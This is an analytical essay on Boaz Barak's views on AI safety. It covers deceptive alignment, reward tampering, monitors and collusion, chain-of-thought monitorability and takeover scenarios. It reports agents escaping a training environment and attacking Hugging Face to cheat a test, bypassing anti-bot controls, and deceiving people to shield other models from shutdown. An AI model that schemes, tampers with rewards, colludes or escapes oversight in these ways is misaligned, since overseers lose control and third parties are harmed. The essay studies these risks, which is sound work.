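The argument depends mostly on the first claim. An elaborate weather model easily beats a simple rule over a few days, but further ahead its forecasts drift towards the average and the advantage disappears. Barak and Edelman think economic forecasting is similar. They cite Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters work on moderately difficult questions, because effort is wasted on very easy or hopeless ones. If companies and countries are this chaotic, then beyond a fairly short horizon a mind far better than ours will predict what happens to them no better than we can.

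They also looked for the pattern in human careers. Dal Bó and colleagues had collected the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, along with their later occupations and earnings:

| Occupation | Test score (standard deviations above the mean) | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
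| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak argues that fast information processing is not the key to leadership. If it were, leaders would have cognitive test scores in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. But the heads of large firms score lower than doctors while earning three times as much.

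This is weak evidence. In the same table, the heads of larger firms score higher, which suggests that intelligence helps, or at least that the people who choose chief executives think so. The average would also fall short of the top 0.1% if anything else mattered for the job, such as experience or charm, because few people are exceptional at everything. And the scores cover only the human range, so they don't show what a mind well outside it could do with a company.

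Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objected to the weather analogy in the discussion that followed. She argued that the effects of a chaotic system's starting point fade if the system stays within bounds, but that wealth and technology are nowhere near their bounds and have kept growing for a very long time. She thought this left plenty of room for a better planner. Barak replied that the future has a predictable part, which a simple rule captures about as well as a complicated one, and a chaotic part, which over the long run is noise. Because complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, he argued, simple rules eventually do better. Kosoy was not persuaded and answered that fast processes steer slower ones, so a planner can start from the slow process it wants to change and work back to the fast ones.

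Her side of this exchange seems stronger, because planning isn't the same as forecasting. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can only watch, a chief executive can see how a decision turned out and make another. Someone who is slightly better at each correction can end up far ahead after a few years without having foreseen what would happen.

### What short-term training can produce

The other claims concern how developers build AI. To support the second, Barak and Edelman cite Stockfish, a chess program that borrowed ideas from AlphaZero and then beat programs trained by reinforcement learning. They also suggest that a system that plans far ahead could explain its reasoning to a simpler one, since checking reasoning is easier than discovering it. But borrowing ideas from AlphaZero is very different from extracting a working part of it, and nobody had shown how to do that for a system with long-term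 goals.

The fourth claim rests on the same arithmetic as the compounding of errors over many steps. Suppose a system gets a reward only after a thousand actions, and each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. The system then reaches the reward only about 0.004% of the time, so it almost never learns what it did right. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which isn't possible when running a company.

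The authors infer from this that developers will train powerful systems on short-term objectives, as they already did by having models predict the next token. They doubt that such a system would pick up very different abilities once deployed. They calculate that a worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens a year, so a trillion tokens of training data equals 5 million years of reading. The correct figure is 500,000 years, a tenth of theirs, but that is still more than 12,000 forty-year careers, so their conclusion still holds.

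The sixth claim is about how such training affects a system's goals. An AI programmer might be trained with a reward each time its code passes a set of tests, and in use it might also write the tests for its own future work. It could then write one faulty test, accepting a low score now in return for easy high scores from then on. The authors think this worry is unfounded, because training rewarded success on each task separately and never the total over many tasks.

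They give GPT-3 as an example. During training, the model scored well when it gave a high probability to the word that came next. If in use it were trying to maximise its total score over a long text, it could write "blah" again and again. The first few would score terribly because they are unexpected, but after ten or so the next "blah" is almost certain. To use invented numbers, if an ordinary word loses 3 points and each of the first ten blahs loses 15, a thousand ordinary words lose 3,000 points and a thousand blahs lose little more than 150. GPT-3 doesn't do this. It learned to predict the next word of human writing, not to make its own later words easy to predict.

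### Three ways around the argument

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, wrote the most detailed reply. He agreed that AI would probably be best at short, well-defined tasks and put the risk of a takeover at only 10–20%, but he found that figure far from comforting. He also thought the essay had considered just one reason why AIs might have long-term goals, that people would want AI for long-term planning, and he offered two others.

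One is deceptive alignment. Suppose a model has a long-term goal partway through training. Keeping that goal after training will usually serve it best, so the model behaves well to stop the developers from changing it. Almost any long-term goal would then lead to good behaviour in training, while very few short-term goals would, and behaviour alone doesn't reveal which goal the model has. This undercuts the sixth claim, because a goal unrelated to the training objective becomes correlated with it as soon as the model understands its situation. Christiano guessed a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem in time to matter and resist simple fixes.

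Edelman called the story speculative but plausible. He mainly replied that it would have to happen extremely consistently to establish the second hypothesis, since otherwise people could use the models that came out well. Christiano agreed that inconsistency would help, but pointed out that people might not know which models had come out well. Edelman's reply therefore depends on a test for hidden goals that nobody had.

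In Christiano's other mechanism, a firm judges its AI programmer by results, such as what users report in the first hour after release. This also rewards software that fakes the reports. When the firm discovers the trick weeks later, it adds the case to the training data as behavior to avoid. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways the firm would never notice, which requires thinking further ahead each time. Christiano put the chance of a significant problem of this kind at 40%, which he called a wild guess. Edelman expected firms to notice and act, because a dishonest AI would hurt its employer much as a dishonest accountant does. Another commenter feared that firms would do whatever made the visible problem go away.

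A third objection, which is compatible with nearly everything in the essay, is that a hostile AI could proceed without long plans if they don't work. It could break into computer networks, copy itself onto as many machines as possible and go on from there. Each step would be a short-term engineering task of the kind Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at, and they list hacking among the skills in which it will surpass people.

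Barak's answer was that defenders would have the same skills. Attackers and defenders already race to find the same security holes, and he expected AI to help both without necessarily tipping the balance. The essay also expresses hope that AI will help people prove mathematically that important software is secure. Kosoy warned that such a proof holds only if its assumptions about the hardware are correct, and that outside software it is hard to write down what "secure" means. By this point the dispute has shifted from planning to whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which a theory of horizons can't settle.

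### Longer tasks and the unit-distance proof

Some of the essay's claims about training have held up better than others. Companies now train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 by letting them work through a whole problem, often over thousands of tokens, and rewarding the final answer. The arithmetic behind the fourth claim still holds, but q is now lower, because a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text makes far fewer fatal mistakes than one that starts from nothing. If q falls from 1% to 0.1%, a thousand steps become as learnable as a hundred were before. This training has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and a model can start over as often as necessary. According to the essay, those same features made chess easy to learn.

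The "blah" example doesn't apply to this kind of training, because a model rewarded for a final answer learns to accept a loss now for a gain later, at least within one problem. It still gets no reward for sacrificing one problem to do better on the next, so the essay's reasoning holds between tasks. But that is much less reassuring when a single task can last for days.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak himself concludes that a newer OpenAI model "can conceive and execute long-term plans". He cites its refutation of Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can't grow much faster than n. The summary of the model's reasoning ran to 125 pages.

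The proof counts as a short-term product under the 2022 essay's definition, which includes scientific papers because readers can judge them on their own merits. The model also had no rival changing the problem while it worked. The proof shows that an AI can keep a long chain of reasoning on course, but it provides little evidence about whether superior intelligence helps in a chaotic world full of competitors.

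But Barak uses the proof to argue that models can already plan well and still don't seem to be scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of their own while appearing to do their task). In 2022 he was reassured mainly by what he expected AI to be unable to do better than people, but by 2026 he relies largely on how existing models behave, which he acknowledges could change with the next model.

### North Korea and the balance of power

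The last of Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published in January 2025, is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. His example is North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear bombs and a leader he describes as one of the most misaligned people who ever lived. Two hundred years ago, a country with those weapons might have ruled the world, but today North Korea is poor and isolated because other countries are stronger. He concludes that the harm an agent can do depends on its relative power, not its absolute power.

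Barak treats computation as a rough measure of intelligence and divides it among attackers, defenders and everyone else. Suppose attackers have A units of computation, each worth a to them, and defenders have D units, each worth d. People are roughly safe as long as dD is greater than aA. Smarter AI raises both a and d. Barak admits that it may not raise them equally, but he expects the ratio between them to stay finite, so defenders with a large enough lead in computation can make up for the difference. He adds that very large attacks are disproportionately hard, so killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing the same number in many small attacks.

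Barak's argument depends on there being many strong AI systems, most of them on our side. He writes that "we'd be doomed" if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity.

One reader objected that the number of people a single malicious person can kill has risen with technology, and that superintelligence might increase it sharply. Barak, who takes this kind of worry from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, replies that aligned AIs would discover a dangerous technology first and give people time to prepare. That time helps only if a defence is possible. In 2026 he thought AI would probably favour defenders in computer security, but he was less sure about biological weapons.

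A more serious problem is that the defenders are AIs too. Christiano warned in 2022 that if alignment fails widely, the systems people rely on for protection may join the attack. North Korea's rivals have their own governments and reasons to oppose it, but millions of copies of one AI model have the same training, so whatever is wrong with one is probably wrong with all of them. If that model runs on 40% of the world's computers, a single hidden flaw could move 40% of the computation from D to A. Barak answers that current models' faults, which he calls "bounded misalignment", are of a kind that wouldn't lead them to collude.

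Barak has applied this to the best-known case for despair, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He posted a "non-review" of it in September 2025 and returned to it in the 2026 essay. In the book's scenario, an AI called Sable wants to escape, manipulates its own training to strengthen that wish and gets copies of itself out. It then releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and access to the physical world. Barak finds the scenario in *AI 2027* much more realistic. In it, each AI helps build and align a stronger but less trustworthy successor, until one deliberately makes the next even more misaligned. This scenario depends less on a sudden leap in ability. Barak can't rule it out, but he thinks it has become less likely and would probably come with some warning.

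Barak models the danger described in *AI 2027* by treating the successive AIs as one continuously changing system whose level of misalignment follows a differential equation. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the rate of change were exactly zero, so misalignment will either grow or shrink as AI helps to build AI. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* expresses optimism that developers can make it shrink with enough work and money, without any new discovery, but says that this "remains to be seen".

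If the arrival of AGI goes badly, Barak's best guess is that there will be no single cause. He calls this outcome a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, terrorists use it in an attack, and the American government restricts the best models to laboratories and national security. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one country believes it has a brief military lead and is tempted to strike first.

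## What does Barak think would make powerful AI safe?

Barak's argument about relative power works only if most of the world's AI obeys responsible people. He explained how that might happen in the first five of his *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), and much of his later writing on safety develops these ideas.

### Fifty years of safer aeroplanes

Barak begins by claiming that AI safety will not solve itself. A reasonable counterargument is that companies have a commercial reason to make AI agents trustworthy, because people won't give important work to agents they can't trust. Barak accepts part of this but thinks markets and institutions adapt too slowly. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about a hundred, even though everyone wanted safe flights. AI developers don't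 have 50 years. They also have no single outcome to track, because a general system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

Barak also rejects a popular plan in which developers first build an AI that is expert at AI research, then have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful AI. He expects that by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, AI will already be doing work in which it could cause great harm, because abilities improve unevenly and companies release products as they go. He also doubts that alignment is missing one brilliant idea. In computer security, many systems were still using MD5, a method of fingerprinting data, in 2020, even though experts had known about its weaknesses since 1996.

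A reader fairly asked why an AI scientist couldn't supply many insights instead of one, so Barak's case depends mostly on his argument about timing. That argument is also the basis for his practical proposal that developers always devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computation to safety, instead of putting safety first for a while and productivity afterwards.

### Rules first, values in the gaps

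Barak's third thought is that alignment should aim for "robust reasonable compliance" with a specification, rather than for making AI love humanity. A specification is a written set of rules that developers train an AI system to follow. The AI should follow it exactly where it is clear, and elsewhere follow its spirit in a way that ordinary people, such as jurors, would find reasonable. "Robust" means that the AI does this even when an adversary has written part of its input. Barak says that nobody yet knows how to achieve this.

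Barak prefers ordinary people's judgement to that of experts in ethics. The logician Kurt Gödel claimed to have found a contradiction in the US Constitution that would permit a dictatorship. Barak wants AI that can notice such a contradiction but is reasonable enough not to act on it.

Under "value alignment", high principles determine the rules. Barak's approach differs mainly in that the rules come first, and an AI may appeal to higher values only where its specification has a gap or an ambiguity. For example, if the rules clearly forbid a hospital's AI assistant to disclose patients' records, it must keep them private even if it believes that a particular disclosure would do some good. But if the rules don't cover a paramedic asking about an unconscious patient's allergies, the assistant can use ordinary decency.

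Barak admits that an AI that follows rules could not act like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. It also could not act like John Brown, the militant abolitionist, because most people of his time would not have shared his moral views. Barak thinks this drawback is worth accepting because humans can still change the rules and break them.

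One commenter on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* answered that this shows only that an AI doesn't need to care about people, and that caring would still help. "Make me money" is much easier to put into words than "make my life meaningful", so an AI that works only from instructions may neglect whatever we express badly. The commenter also cited an experiment by Kundu and colleagues, in which training a model on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity made it about as harmless as training it on many specific rules. Barak replied that he does want models to care about people, but that an AI should not practise "jury nullification", in which jurors acquit someone they know to be guilty because they dislike the law.

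Another commenter asked what happens when every reasonable reading of the rules requires something bad. Barak hopes AI will behave like the better human judges, who interpret a law more creatively the more extreme its consequences would be. This is sensible, but it blurs his own distinction, because an AI that decides when a result is too extreme to accept is using its values to overrule a clear text.

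### Machines that obey

Barak made obedience central to his definition of success in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). The title plays on *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his 2026 post "All Watched Over", Barak recalls that Amodei's title comes from a 1967 poem by Brautigan that inspired California's early computer hobbyists.

Barak would call the technical problem solved if developers could train AIs of any level of intelligence to follow the words and intent of their instructions, and to report faithfully on their reasoning and actions when asked. This standard doesn't require the AI to be incapable of harm, since someone could still give it harmful instructions.

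Barak expects better and better approximations to this goal, not a guarantee, and compares the problem to cryptography. In cryptography, the computation needed for an attack grows exponentially with the defender's effort, so adding ten bits to a key can make an attack take about a thousand times as much computation. If it grew only with the square of the defender's effort, the defender would need about 32 times the effort for the same gain. Nobody knows which kind of relationship holds between the reliability of alignment and the computation developers use for it. If it is the weaker kind, the "nines" of reliability Barak wants could take an extremely large amount of computation.

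Barak worries more about partly solving alignment than about failing completely. Developers might align AI well enough to sell it and then discover too late that it fails in rare situations, which he calls the alignment "uncanny valley". He thinks companies would increase this danger if they kept their best models for internal research, because no amount of internal testing can reproduce public use.

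AI that reliably obeys would bring a different danger. In January, Barak had accepted that no AI would break protocol to prevent a disaster, as Stanislav Petrov did. In June he explained why this troubled him. A government needs employees to carry out its abuses of power, and they sometimes refuse or talk to the press. A government with an endless supply of intelligent, obedient agents would no longer face that obstacle. Barak suggests keeping people in charge of high-stakes decisions and requiring the government's AI to put the constitution and other laws ahead of its orders. He also wants the AI's prompts and messages to be open to freedom-of-information requests. These safeguards must be law before a government wants to get around them.

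### The dispute over Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it hopes to give its model Claude. The document attributes most foreseeable failures of AI to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of wisdom, so Anthropic prefers to cultivate values and judgement instead of relying mainly on clear rules.

Barak replied with *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026). He describes alignment as a triangle whose corners are general principles, operational policies and personality. He values policies and personality but gives little weight to principles, and he thinks Anthropic leans too far towards personality. He admires much of the constitution, especially its strict standard of honesty and its concern about people using AI to seize power. But he thinks it overlooks one of the main purposes of rules, which is to let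 people debate them, decide on them and then all follow them, including those who lost the argument. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has a revision procedure and a public record of changes.

Barak was most surprised by Anthropic's hope that, if a true, universal ethics exists, Claude will eventually be good by that standard. He takes this to mean that Claude should ignore Anthropic's rules if it discovers such an ethics, and he doubts that AI should lead us in ethics. His reading goes further than the wording, which expresses an "eventual hope", and Anthropic asks Claude in the same document not to undermine human control. Still, a commenter lent his worry some support by pointing out that the Marquis de Sade also claimed to derive his morality from nature.

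Another commenter on *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* made the best argument for Anthropic's approach. Good rules would be enough if models always complied with them, but training may give a model values that its developers never chose. Anthropic at least tries to influence those values, whereas a specification does little once a model no longer tries to follow it. Barak accepts that character matters in new situations, so the two sides differ more in emphasis than in kind. There is also little evidence to settle the disagreement. When Barak gave ChatGPT and Claude the same prompts in a lecture, he found their answers more similar than different. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #162* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, judges that Anthropic's approach already produces better results and is more likely to keep working in more capable models.

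### An alarm as well as a lock

Barak's fourth thought is about how people can catch an AI, or its users, misbehaving. He quotes his former Microsoft colleague Butler Lampson, who used to say that burglars stay away from a house because of its alarm, not its lock. Most safety work tries to make models refuse harmful requests, but someone determined to build a biological weapon will try again after a refusal.

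Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and someone makes 50 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If a detector flags only 10% of such requests, the chance that it misses all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A detector that misses most dangerous requests may therefore be more useful than a model that refuses nearly all of them, although real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who finds a way past the detector can use it again.

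It also explains why detection is intrusive. Barak imagines a question about biology that 90% of people ask for good reasons and 10% for bad ones. An alarm triggered by that question alone would be wrong nine times out of ten, so someone must investigate, and investigators need to know who is asking and why. Barak recognises that this conflicts with privacy. In 2026 he proposed that only AI monitors should read users' data, under strict rules about what they may report and how long anyone may keep the data. That would protect people from curious employees, but a government able to rewrite the monitors' rules would have a ready-made surveillance system.

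Barak's fifth thought is that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. He suspects that what happens inside a model is messy, so any description simple enough to understand will fail too often to rely on for safety. We already hold companies to contracts and regulations without fully understanding how those companies work. He does think interpretability is useful for diagnosis, such as finding out which of two training methods leads to more deception. He expected reading a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", to be more reliable than studying its internal numbers.

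A commenter objected that without such tools, developers may be unable to tell an aligned model from one that is pretending. Barak prefers to define pretending as following the specification during tests and departing from it when the model can tell no one is looking. That definition is clear, but a behavioural test can't show whether a model is pretending if the model recognises the test.

### Monitors and bounded misalignment

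Barak wants AI to do much of the monitoring because people can't review everything that a vast number of agents do. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, from July 2026, he explains why he thinks this can work. Current models make things up, disobey and cheat, but when a model fails at task X, the failure is usually related to X. The model may follow its instructions literally but not do what the user meant, or break a rule any user would have taken for granted in order to finish. It generally does not pretend to do X while pursuing an unrelated goal Z. Barak calls this "bounded misalignment". He says in a footnote that he isn't defining the term precisely or justifying the claim, and that more capable models might behave differently.

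Barak's case for monitors depends on models having no secret goals. If one model does a task and another monitors it, and neither has a secret goal, they have no reason to collude. If each monitor misses 20% of failures, three independent monitors will all miss a given failure with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the three collude with one another, the second and third add nothing, and if they also collude with the model they are checking, they may report nothing at all. Without collusion, a monitor can also be at least as capable as the model it checks.

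Independence is a strong assumption, however, because monitors can share a blind spot without colluding, especially if they are copies of one model. Suppose each monitor misses 20% of failures, including 5% that no monitor can see, and the rest of its misses are independent of the other monitors'. Three monitors together then miss about 5.4%, and a thousand would still miss 5%. Bounded misalignment by itself rules out only collusion, though giving the monitors different prompts may reduce their shared blind spots.

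*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) plots Barak's intuitions rather than data. The graphs show capabilities growing exponentially, alignment improving too slowly for the rising stakes, little scheming, and a society that isn't preparing. He calls the lack of significant scheming or collusion perhaps the most important good news in AI safety, because it lets people use models to monitor other models when human supervision is no longer enough.

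Mowshowitz accepted the graphs of capabilities and society but not the other two. He thinks the alignment graph measures "mundane alignment", meaning whether today's systems do what we want, and is weak evidence about systems much smarter than we are. He would relabel the other graph "observed scheming", since a model that would quickly be caught has little reason to scheme. He also describes a study in which several models deceived people to save other models from being shut down. Barak's monitors would be useless if they covered for other models in this way, though the study doesn't show that monitors do so in ordinary use.

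Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made a deeper objection, which Mowshowitz reprints. Barak asked whether he agreed that models mostly do what we ask and have become better at it, but expected a sudden break later. Soares agreed about the models but said he expected no break. He compared them to humans, who gradually came to understand genetic fitness and invented birth control without ever suddenly starting to scheme against evolution. A model may likewise understand what we want without caring about it, and the difference may show only when it has better options. Soares's argument doesn't require scheming, so the absence of scheming doesn't answer it.

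### The incidents of 2026

Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that an OpenAI agent escaped from its closed training environment that summer and coordinated with other agents to attack the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its Astra models for two weeks and slowed its plans for larger ones.

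The agents' aim fits bounded misalignment well, since they were trying to get a better result on their task. This is limited comfort, because a failure related to the task still led to an attack on another company. The coordination is also awkward for Barak, because agents with the same task can work together against the rules without sharing a hidden long-term goal. However, nothing in this case shows that a monitor would have joined them.

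According to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), systems that read the models' reasoning would have alerted security more than a day before the breach, but they were not running. In *Red Alert*, the critic Gary Marcus (2026) notes that OpenAI itself said better monitoring might have prevented the incident. This supports Barak's view that monitors can work and, even more strongly, his first thought, that nobody gets safety automatically.

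Some cases of an agent breaking rules to finish a job are less serious. In September the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) discussed an agent that had bypassed a website's anti-bot controls to get a file that was already public. He called this "genie-like behavior" and objected to treating every instance as a cyberattack. He worries more about human hackers who use AI.

The larger problem for Barak is that monitors may soon have less visible reasoning to read. In September, safety researchers said that Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that laboratories might have to slow down when they can no longer show that their systems are safe. He wrote that no laboratory had sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist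 Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

In November Pachocki and his colleagues published OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Better basic training and some design changes improve models' unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

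If each monitor's miss rate rises from 20% to 50%, three independent monitors miss 12.5% of failures instead of 0.8%. The monitors would also be less independent, because they would all be missing the same evidence. They can still check a model's actions, but often only after the model has begun them. Barak wrote in July that careful monitoring should reveal whether misalignment stops being bounded, but this becomes harder to rely on as monitors have less evidence. No post title on Windows on Theory from August to early October 2026 refers to the incident, though he may have responded elsewhere.

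### What could go wrong by 2030

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* discusses these technical questions alongside political ones. Barak considers five overlapping kinds of disaster: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, a few people taking power within a democracy, a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries, and the "hot mess". He thinks the "hot mess" is the most likely outcome if AGI goes badly, though he still thinks AGI is more likely to go well.

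Measures to prevent one disaster can cause another. Restricting access to the best models, for example, could help prevent bioweapons attacks but also concentrate power. Barak leans towards wide access, with narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. In his hot-mess example, American restrictions on the best models help start the arms race with China, and people learn what the secret models can do partly because some of them act in the outside world without permission.

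Barak thinks an AI's good character can't prevent a seizure of power. He doesn't want an "AI Snowden" that leaks secrets on its own judgement, and a model working in a classified facility can't follow outside news that would show it what it is part of. The same isolation could make AI a good inspector. Officials can erase its memory afterwards, so they can show it more secrets than they would show a person, and it can read so many documents that nobody can hide wrongdoing among them. Barak therefore wants legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI too. This answers his worry about obedient machines more convincingly than trusting them to rebel, but it depends on those in power giving the inspectors access.

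Barak has several doubts about a pause in AI development. Companies that couldn't train new models might compete harder to sell the old ones, and the leaders would keep their lead, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that already had the bomb. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and developers might disguise training as ordinary use. He also isn't confident that governments would use the time well. He finds one argument for a pause most compelling, which is that alignment research could catch up. In March he wrote that a pause was neither feasible nor practical, but by July he wanted research into how to verify one, and wrote that a verified pause "should certainly be one of the policy options we consider".
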